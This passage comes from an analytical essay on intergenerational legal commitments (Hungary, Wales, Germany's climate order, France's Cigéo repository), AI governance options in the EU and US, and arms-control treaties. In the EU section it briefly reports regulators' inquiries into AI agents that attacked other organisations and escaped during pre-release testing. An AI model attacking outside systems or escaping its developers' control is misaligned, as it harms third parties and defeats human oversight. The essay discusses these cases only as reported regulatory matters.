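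Hungary's new constitution took effect on the same day. Krajnyák's *Hungary* describes it as a progressive approach to protecting future generations. The constitution obliges the state to preserve natural resources for them and provides for a deputy commissioner to defend their interests. Parliament therefore gave future generations more protection on paper while weakening the office meant to represent them. The governing party had a two-thirds majority, enough to write the constitution it wanted, so a supermajority requirement would not have saved Fülöp's office.

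In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit, partly because the constitution requires the state to protect groundwater for future generations. The president had asked the court to review the bill before he signed it, which the deputy commissioner had no power to do.

### The Welsh Act and the United Nations declaration

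Wales gave its commissioner much less power. The National Assembly for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (2015) requires public bodies to pursue a set of well-being goals and creates a commissioner to "advise and assist" them. The commissioner can make recommendations, and a public body that rejects one must publish its reasons and say what it will do instead, as latham.london's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 and the public trust doctrine* (2017) explains.

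The best-known test of the Act was a proposed relief road for the M4 motorway, which would have crossed protected wetlands near Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and other opponents also appealed to the Act. In June 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road, although the inspector who led the public inquiry had recommended building it. Drakeford cited both the cost, which was well over £1 billion, and the environmental damage. The Act may have made it easier for him to put the environment first, but a government short of money might have cancelled the road anyway.

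People who have tried to rely on the Act in court have had less success. Campaigners argued that Neath Port Talbot council breached the Act when it decided to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Lambert, refused to let the case proceed, calling the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and saying that it applied to a class of people rather than individuals, according to BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*. Local Government Lawyer's *Court refuses permission for challenge to decision by Welsh council* adds that the claim would have failed even if the claimant had been entitled to bring it, because the council had done what the Act required. The ruling came before any full hearing, so it doesn't settle whether anyone can enforce the Act.

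In a 2024 answer to a parliamentary question, Senedd's *WQ93022 (e)*, the Welsh Government's chief legal adviser still describes the well-being goals as a "legally-binding common purpose". This is compatible with the judge's view, since a public body can have a legal duty that individuals can't enforce in court. Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation*, accept that the Act has difficulties but argue that it also has notable legal effects. Of the three offices, only the Welsh commissioner's has kept its original form. Welsh politicians may tolerate it because it has no power to stop them, though it can embarrass them.

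In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. It lists principles and commitments but has no legal force. A state that ignores it doesn't have to explain why, unlike a Welsh council that rejects its commissioner's advice. The main opportunity to compare promises with results will be a review meeting at the General Assembly session that opens in 2028.

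### The German climate order

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, goes further than these arrangements because people can take the government to court over it. Article 20a requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility towards future generations.

A 2019 law required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and committed it to becoming climate-neutral by 2050. It set yearly limits only up to 2030 and left the government to decide in 2025 how the cuts would continue. Several groups of mostly young people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, in a case usually named after one of them, the activist Luisa Neubauer.

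In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the judges rejected most of the complaints. They did not find that the targets breached the state's duty to protect life, or Article 20a itself. But they ruled that the law violated the complainants' freedom, for the following reasons:

1. The constitution requires Germany to stop contributing to global warming eventually, so there is a limit to how much it may still emit.
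2. People still cause emissions in nearly everything they do, including travelling, working and heating their homes.
3. Emissions today irreversibly use up part of what is left. The more people emit now, the more severely the state will have to restrict the same activities later, and the less time there will be to develop alternatives.
4. A law that permits generous emissions today is therefore already restricting freedom after 2030, and the legislature has to justify this now.

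The court said that one generation must not use up large portions of the carbon budget while bearing "a relatively minor share of the reduction effort". Because the constitution protects freedom over time, legislators have to spread the burden of cutting emissions fairly between present and future generations.

The people who won this case were already alive. The court said that the state has a duty to protect unborn people, but that they do not yet hold fundamental rights that anyone could claim on their behalf. Bodle and Sina (2021) likewise stress in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* that the right to protection from climate change belongs to people living now. The court also refused to let environmental associations sue as advocates of nature. Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the argument about freedom, because Germany's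 future restrictions would not apply to them.

The young Germans could bring their complaint before the restrictions arrived because the court accepted that by then the harm would be irreversible and a complaint might be futile. Suing early avoids the problem in Musk's case against OpenAI, where the jury found that he had sued too late. Young people can stand in for later generations quite well when both face the same danger, but not when the harm will begin only after everyone now living has died.

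### The carbon-budget arithmetic

The court needed an estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, had estimated that the world could emit 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) from 2018 onwards for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, or 1,170 gigatonnes for the same chance of limiting it to 2°C. A German advisory council of scientists chose a limit of 1.75°C and gave Germany a share based on its 1.1% of the world's population. It calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards.

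The 2019 law allowed about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, and carbon dioxide makes up about 88% of Germany's emissions:

7 × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030

6.7 − 6.2 = 0.5 gigatonnes left afterwards

The court noted that the remainder would barely last another year at the emission levels expected for 2031. Germany would then have to become climate-neutral almost immediately, which the complainants called an "emergency stop".

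These figures are very uncertain. The IPCC warned that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could, by itself, make its global budget wrong by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Germany's 1.1% share of that error is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two-thirds of its remaining budget. Dividing emissions by population was also a judgment about fairness, which the constitution doesn't settle.

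The court therefore refused to treat 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact limit. The estimate was too rough to show that the 2030 target was illegal, so the court left the target in force. But the estimate did show that the danger was serious, and the true budget was as likely to be smaller as larger, so the legislature had to prepare for a difficult period after 2030. The court gave it until the end of 2022 to set out how the cuts would continue.

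### How Germany tightened the law and then loosened it

The legislature acted within months. Greipl and Hugo report in *Fünf Jahre Klima-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* that an amendment in effect from August 2021 required emissions cuts of 65% by 2030 and 88% by 2040, and brought climate neutrality forward to 2045. This went beyond the ruling, which had not required a tougher target for 2030. A general election was due that September, so the politicians may have been responding to voters as well as to the court.

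In 2024 a different coalition loosened the law without changing these headline targets. Until then, sectors such as transport and buildings each had a binding limit. Now only Germany's total emissions count, so good results in electricity generation can make up for poor ones in transport. According to *Umweltverbände kritisieren Stellungnahme zu Klima-Verfassungsbeschwerden*, a press release from Deutsche Umwelthilfe, one of the groups challenging the change, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research criticised the new correction mechanism because it takes effect only after targets are missed two years in a row.

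There is a reasonable case for the amendment, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a power station, and a flexible rule lets a country make the cheapest cuts first. But Germany has to become climate-neutral in every sector eventually. If transport makes little progress while cuts in electricity generation make up the difference, drivers may have to reduce their emissions abruptly in the 2040s.

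Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung soll zu Klima-Klagen Stellung nehmen* (2025) reports that five associations and about 54,000 people filed constitutional complaints. As of April 2026, the court had not decided them. Since 2021 it has rejected several other climate complaints, including one that sought a general speed limit on motorways.

Meanwhile, lawmakers have kept loosening the rules. A 2026 heating law removed a ban on running boilers on oil or gas that would have started in 2045, although it requires new boilers to use a growing share of climate-neutral fuels from 2029. In November the environmental group BUND announced a complaint against this and two other laws. It argues that boilers installed today could still produce emissions well into the 2050s, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*. The economics ministry replied that the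 government was keeping to its climate targets.

Both claims could be true for years, because a government can keep a target for 2045 while dropping the measures needed to reach it. The 2021 order makes the target harder to abandon. A legislature that wants to weaken the overall climate goal has to do so openly and justify it, unless new research shows warming is less dangerous than scientists feared, whereas changes to the supporting rules attract less attention.

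The targets still give people grounds to sue. On 29 January 2026, Germany's highest administrative court ruled that the targets are binding and that environmental associations can sue to have an inadequate climate programme improved (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023*, 2026). The shortfall up to 2030 was by then about 25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to detektor.fm's *Bundesregierung muss beim Klimaschutz nachbessern*. Proving that the programme fell short would have been much harder without a numerical target.

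### France's law on reversible disposal

While Germany's order limits how much the present generation may use up, France has had to decide what to do with nuclear waste that already exists and will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The plan, called Cigéo, is to bury it about 500 metres down in clay near Bure, in eastern France. Parliament ordered fifteen years of research in 1991, chose deep disposal in 2006, and in July 2016 passed a law defining what it means for disposal to be reversible.

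The Sénat's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d'une installation de stockage* describes reversibility as a capacity that belongs to "successive generations". They must be able either to go on building and operating the repository, or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The law turns this into practical requirements:

- The operator has to build the repository in stages, with a design and working methods that it can adapt to new technology or a change in energy policy.
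- People must be able to retrieve waste packages already underground, for a period consistent with the plans for operating and closing the site.
- The operator must review how well all this is working at least every five years.
- The repository must remain reversible for a period set in its licence, which can't be shorter than 100 years.
- Only a new law can authorise final closure.

The last two requirements appear in the text debated at the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 11 juillet 2016* (2016). *Les revues de réversibilité* (2026), by Anccli, the association of local committees that monitor nuclear sites, notes that the nuclear safety authority also may not allow the repository to start full operation unless it is reversible.

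A later parliament could repeal the 2016 law by a simple majority, but the tunnels would still be open. Removing the option to retrieve the waste would also require sealing the repository. That would take years and give opponents time to react, whereas a vote can end most of the other commitments in this section immediately.

Keeping a repository open is expensive and can be dangerous. Engineers design deep repositories to be safe without upkeep once sealed, but an open one needs ventilation, maintenance and guards, and it can flood or catch fire. For illustration, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year would add up to about 10% over 100 years. A society that collapsed or ran out of money might also abandon the site before closing it. The French law takes some account of these objections by requiring the operator to ensure reversibility without compromising safety, public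 health or the environment.

The rule about closure also has a weakness, because the repository stays open if parliament can't agree on a closure law. That is the right default for the first decades, when people are most likely to find a fault or a better method, but it gets worse as the tunnels age, since deadlock would then prolong the danger.

It is also unclear whether people could retrieve the waste. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that reversibility seemed possible only during the very first decades of operation, according to Bure-en-Retz's *Extrait rapport commission sûreté nucléaire*, an extract published by opponents of the project. The environmental federation France Nature Environnement told the inquiry that retrieving the packages was technically unthinkable.

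France has already had a bad experience with a promise of reversible storage. From 1999, the company Stocamine stored toxic, non-radioactive waste in a former potash mine in Alsace, under a permit that described the storage as reversible. A fire stopped deliveries in 2002, and the mine's tunnels were slowly closing around the waste. Workers eventually removed a small part of it, mainly waste containing mercury, and the state decided to seal in the rest.

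Associations opposed to Cigéo challenged the reversibility rules before the Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, in 2023. The Council held that legislators choosing how to meet present needs must take care not to compromise future generations' ability to meet their own (Marolleau, 2023, *Conformité du stockage des déchets radioactifs à la Constitution*). It nevertheless upheld the rules. In early 2026 the operator was still consulting on how to organise the five-yearly reviews. The law has survived for ten years, but no waste has gone into Cigéo yet, so nobody has had to retrieve any.

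### What went with survival

| Commitment | Is it in the constitution? | Who can sue? | Is there a measurable limit? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission | No | Nobody | No | Closed after five years |
| Hungary's commissioner | Yes, as a deputy's post from 2012 | The commissioner, until 2012 | No | Lost independence and most staff |
| Welsh commissioner and Act | No | Possibly nobody | No | Kept, with weak powers |
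| German climate targets | The duty is, the numbers aren't | People alive now, and associations over programmes | Yes, yearly totals | Tightened in 2021, supporting rules loosened since |
| French reversibility law | The general principle is | Associations, among others | Yes, at least 100 years | In force but untested |

The German and French commitments both have a constitutional basis, people who can sue and a number to measure them by, but the table does not establish that these three features make a commitment last. France also plans to keep the waste physically retrievable. The German commitment has no equivalent because nobody can yet remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale.

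But Wales has kept its office with none of these features, and Hungary's office lost its independence just as the constitution began to mention the office. Four features, each present or absent, give sixteen combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The countries also differ in ways that may matter more, such as how far governments respect their courts. A commitment can also survive because it gets in nobody's way. Israel's legislators closed their commission partly because it got in theirs, so a ranking by survival alone would put a weak office above one that was closed because it had an effect.

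The cases support the more modest claim that these features help when someone has the right to use them and wants to. The German targets allowed outsiders to show a court what had gone wrong, although they did not prevent the government from changing course. Hungary's constitution didn't protect the commissioner, but it gave the president grounds to challenge the bill on wells.

### Which of these features do AI decisions share?

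Some AI decisions are as irreversible as emitting carbon dioxide. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so someone who challenges the release afterwards will be too late, just as the young Germans would have been if they had waited until 2031 to sue. Many living people would also have a claim, since today's children will have to live with most of the consequences.

The German argument would still be hard to repeat for AI. It worked because the constitution already required climate neutrality, which made later restrictions on freedom legally foreseeable. Article 20a covers the natural foundations of life and animals but doesn't mention AI. A claimant could rely instead on the state's general duty to protect life, but the court gives legislators wide discretion over how to fulfil it, and in 2021 the complaints based on that duty failed.

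AI also has no equivalent of the carbon budget. Warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, so scientists can convert a temperature limit into tonnes of emissions and divide them between countries and years. Regulators can count the computing power used to train a model, but no formula converts it into how much choice later generations will have. One model may be harmless while another, trained with less computing power, helps someone make a weapon. A limit on computing power could still be useful in court because it would be easy to check, but its link to the harm would be much weaker than the link between emissions and warming.

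Retrievability may be easier to copy. A government that wants AI to run its benefits system could borrow from Cigéo by automating one office at a time and requiring a new law before closing the last office run by people. Once a year, it could hand one automated office back to its staff for a month. This would cost money every year, as keeping a repository open does, but it would show early on if staff could no longer take the work back. Reviews every five years would be far too slow, though, given that Anthropic revised its safety policy four times in less than five months.

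The German judges also said that the state could not evade its responsibility by pointing to other countries' emissions, even though Germany produces about 2% of the world's carbon dioxide. They reasoned that Germany needed other states' cooperation and so had to avoid giving them reasons to hold back. AI companies and governments often excuse themselves by pointing to others. Anthropic, for example, pointed to its competitors when it withdrew its promise to pause.

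Both could be right, because the two situations differ. Each tonne of emissions Germany avoids reduces warming a little, whatever other countries do. A pause by one AI developer might achieve nothing if a rival published an equally dangerous model a month later. But the court's point about trust applies in both situations, since a government that refuses to restrain its own companies will find it hard to persuade other governments to restrain theirs.

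## Can governments keep the power to act on AI without deciding yet?

A legislator who doesn't yet know what to restrict can wait for more evidence, but by then AI may be much harder to restrict. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

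Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended making decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply when they found a mistake. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply a similar idea to governments. They think a government should avoid regulating AI heavily for now while acquiring the staff, information and legal powers to regulate it well if it has to.

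### The assumptions

Winter and Bullock's argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop "transformative" AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. Governments will inevitably have to exercise some oversight of a technology that matters so much to national security.
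4. Governments need years to build the capacity for this, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

An undated preview of the essay by Winter and Bullock lists a fifth premise, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Without that premise, people who expect AI to do more harm than good can also accept the argument.

The fourth assumption makes the matter urgent. If an agency takes four years to build and clear signs of danger appear two years before the danger itself, a government that waits for those signs before it starts building will finish two years after the danger arrives.

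### Neither the market alone nor strict precaution

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which governments mostly just enforce existing laws. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this, because they think excessive regulation of nuclear power prolonged air pollution that has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI turns out to have comparable military uses, governments will step in even if libertarians object, and an unprepared government may do it clumsily. Companies that dislike regulation therefore have a reason to want competent regulators.

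The strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might endanger the public until its developer proves it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm a ban can do. They accept that a milder version, which weighs the costs of acting against those of not acting, may be compatible with their own approach. They are less persuaded that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any benefit, because AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, and authoritarian states would keep developing it if democracies stopped.

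They also distrust rules that legislators write in advance. The US Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. Rules are hard to drop once people have adapted to them, so a premature law can create the same problem as a premature technology.

Where evidence is lacking, Winter and Bullock rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This rule is weak support for waiting when a technology might end civilisation, because people can only derive it from technologies that civilisation survived.

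### What governments would acquire

Winter and Bullock would first have companies report sensitive information, such as test results and security measures, to an agency in confidence, and publish the rest so that academics and journalists could examine it. Later, auditors would check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it.

Whistleblower protection would help governments learn what companies don't disclose. Winter and Bullock want it to apply even if nobody has broken the law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and they think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning.

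They also want agencies to be able to update rules without a new statute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its best reasoning system. Changing the threshold would have required another bill. Legislators could also write "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

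Governments would test models themselves. They would also help companies protect model weights from theft, since no government can control how people use a model that a foreign power has stolen. Security standards would be voluntary, but companies might have to meet them to win federal contracts. Winter and Bullock consider skilled staff the most important measure. Their ideas include a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

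The approach is "radical" because its proponents would have governments spend almost unlimited money on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of making the AI transition go better would justify the cost. That argument holds only for measures that are very unlikely to do harm, and money may not be enough. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and the approach's proponents still think it gets far too little.

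### Are the burdens on companies negligible?

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. This is plausible for reporting requirements. They describe a rule proposed under President Biden as requiring about five companies to send the Commerce Department an email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the rule but didn't object to it in principle. The companies would have had to compile test results for the email, but careful companies run such tests anyway.

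The essay does not estimate the total cost. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are more of a burden than reporting, and that badly designed reporting rules could become onerous. The European Union's experience suggests they may be too optimistic about how many companies would be affected. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of EU requests went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggested, though his firm represents AI providers.

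The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gives a much larger figure. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the US government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it does little to show what a reporting duty costs.

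The claim that governments can keep the power to act on AI without deciding yet is most convincing for powers they hold but don't use. A power to test models before release puts little burden on a company until officials spend two months on a test. But even an unused power may lead companies to change their plans if they expect officials to use it. That could be a burden or a benefit, depending on what they were planning.

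### Delay, abuse and decay

A government could announce that it was building capacity and never restrict anything. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter laws can support these measures and keep campaigning, because nothing as sweeping as a treaty banning frontier AI has a realistic chance soon. They accept that imminent danger could make restrictions necessary, but they don't say what evidence would justify them. When Bullock (2026) restated the case in the newsletter AI Frontiers, a reader commented that deciding when to use the option was the harder problem. Under an if-then rule, legislators would have to name the trigger in advance, but they could also remove it as it came closer, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

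Even a well-prepared government may act too late. If a company publishes a dangerous model's weights the day before a ban passes, even a skilled agency can't get them back. The security measures protect weights from thieves, but they don't stop the owner from publishing them. A government that refrains from regulating keeps its own choices open partly by leaving companies free to take steps that limit other people's choices. A few narrow rules against irreversible steps would therefore serve the purpose of radical optionality better than having no rules.

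Officials might also abuse new powers. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. They think the US Department of War appears to have misused such powers to punish Anthropic for lawful positions in a contract negotiation. They argue that skill at testing models is much harder to turn against citizens. They also want elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Bullock admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new powers. White House supervision doesn't protect against abuse that starts there, and experts on loan from AI companies may be reluctant to upset their future employers.

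Winter and Bullock don't directly answer the worry that unused capacity will decay. If an agency loses a fifth of its experts every year and replaces none, it will have about a third left after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Regular testing would give staff a reason to stay and something to practise on. But political support can disappear faster than staff. Officials abandoned the Biden-era reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

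### What the European Union can now do

The EU comes closest to having these powers in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models for testing and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the year before these powers took effect, the Commission says, its AI Office received information from developers of the most advanced models and held talks with them.

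At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' worth. The maximum fine is a percentage, so it grows with the company, but the power-shift problem remains if the gain from breaking the rules grows faster than revenue.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission's official text of the law, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If tests raise serious concern about a risk to the EU as a whole, it can also ask the provider to reduce that risk. If the provider offers commitments to do so, the Commission can make them binding, so that the company can't drop them on its own. A recall would do little once a model's weights were public.

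So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (according to Mätzler) or 29 August (according to Mondaq). Some concerned security and outside testing, others copyright and training data. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations. According to a Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Constantin (2026) describes this report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not verify it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

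The case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the attacks because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the attacks could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the EU can withdraw a model from the market but can do little about one that escapes before release. OpenAI's internal power to halt releases did not help at that stage either.

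The AI Office may also lack the people to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU could repeal the powers only if the Commission proposed it and the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed. This is harder than passing an ordinary national law, but not very slow. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, and the change was law by late July 2026. Political pressure could also weaken the powers without a repeal. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the Commission could avoid a quarrel with him by leaving its powers unused.

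### What three American states have stored up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer doesn't follow its own framework. Before this law, a developer that ignored its safety policy mainly risked criticism, unless it had misled the public. Developers may still change their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic's third-quarter sales came to about $1 million every eight minutes, so publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

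SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but Winter and Bullock point out that its new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer who came across a danger by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so a later governor will inherit staff as well as documents. Illinois has enacted an audit law, SB 315, which should let later officials compare a company's account of its safety work with an auditor's. The California and New York laws don't give officials a general power to stop a release. A later legislature that wanted one would have better evidence, but it would still have to pass a new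 law.

| Law | What a later government can do that it couldn't before | How it could lose the power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test a general-purpose model, seek its recall, fine its provider and make the provider's commitments binding | A new EU law |
| California's SB 53 | Penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework or failing to report a serious incident | Repeal by the state legislature, or a federal override |
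| New York's RAISE Act | From 2027, enforce similar duties with the help of a specialised office | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Use audits to check a developer's claims | The same |

In each state, a simple majority of legislators can repeal these laws with the governor's signature, but the greater threat to them has come from the federal government.

### Federal efforts to override the states

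Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because it would have overridden state laws without replacing them. The moratorium would also have been hard to reverse, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. They think Congress should first decide how to regulate something, or decide not to, and only then override the state laws that conflict with that decision.

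The Trump administration has since tried to weaken state AI laws without new legislation. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law lacks many of the old one's safety and testing requirements.

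Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. States can therefore lose a power, or fail to gain one, without any change in federal law.

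A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The freeze would have expired automatically, but it would have left states powerless against any new danger that appeared before then. Fiefia told a panel in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

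The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which are most of what the three state laws cover. Federal requirements would apply instead, so the bill is much closer to what Winter and Bullock recommend than the moratorium is. But a single federal repeal could remove the protection everywhere. A fixed computing threshold could also become obsolete, as SB 1047's cost threshold would have done.

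After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed a federal "floor" instead, which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. This would preserve more options, because stronger state laws would remain in force if a later Congress repealed the federal one. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the industry's main complaint.

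Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could also veto the bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds required in each chamber.

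## Could treaties, or AI systems that enforce them, bind states?

A national AI law doesn't reach most foreign developers, and legislators hesitate to restrain their own companies while rivals abroad carry on. Governments could use a treaty to restrain domestic and foreign companies at once. However, no court can force a powerful state to comply with a treaty, and most arms-control treaties allow members to leave. How well a treaty holds depends on its exit terms, on whether members can detect cheating, and on how much a state would gain by leaving.

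### Three treaties and their exits

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each of them only a few interceptors against nuclear missiles. The reasoning was that neither would strike first if it couldn't stop the retaliation. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

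President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because he wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. The treaty ended the following June. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued him for withdrawing without Congress's consent, but a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether he needed that consent. Russia objected and abandoned another arms treaty, but that treaty had never taken effect, so the United States lost little by withdrawing.

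Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear sites. A state can leave on three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and said it had only one day of notice left to serve, because it had served the rest in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and United Nations sanctions have not made it disarm.

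The Antarctic mining ban is much harder to leave. It is part of an environmental protocol signed in Madrid in 1991, which took effect in 1998. The ban doesn't expire in 2048, although people often say it does. Until then, changing it requires the unanimous agreement of the states with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty. From 2048 any of them can call a review conference, but all 26 states that had voting rights in 1991 would still have to ratify a change, and binding rules on mining would have to replace the ban. If the conference adopts a change that hasn't taken effect after three years, a state may give two years' notice and leave, so the earliest exit by this route is about 2053.

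| | ABM Treaty | NPT | Antarctic mining ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms | Six months' notice | Three months' notice | Two years' notice, only after a failed amendment |
| Who checks | Each side, by satellite | International inspectors | Member states, by inspecting each other's bases |
| Gain from leaving | Missile defences | Nuclear weapons | Little at present, because mining there would be very expensive |
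| What happened | The United States left in 2002 | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 | No state has left |

The mining ban is the hardest of these treaties to leave and the one states are least tempted to abandon, so we can't tell from its survival which of the two protects it. A treaty that is easy to leave can also last. About 190 states have joined the NPT, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most members would rather go without nuclear weapons than live among neighbours who have them.

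Verification worked in both of the treaties that lost a member. Satellites found the radar and inspectors found the discrepancy in the plutonium, but neither could stop a government that had decided to leave. A notice period helps only if the other members can use it to protect themselves. The six months' notice mattered little in 2002, since the United States didn't install its first new interceptors until 2004. A state that still had its chips and engineers when it left an AI treaty could start a large training run the same day.

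### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four of them propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. The main provisions are:

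- **Limits on training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- **Control of chips.** Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Limits on research.** Members ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.
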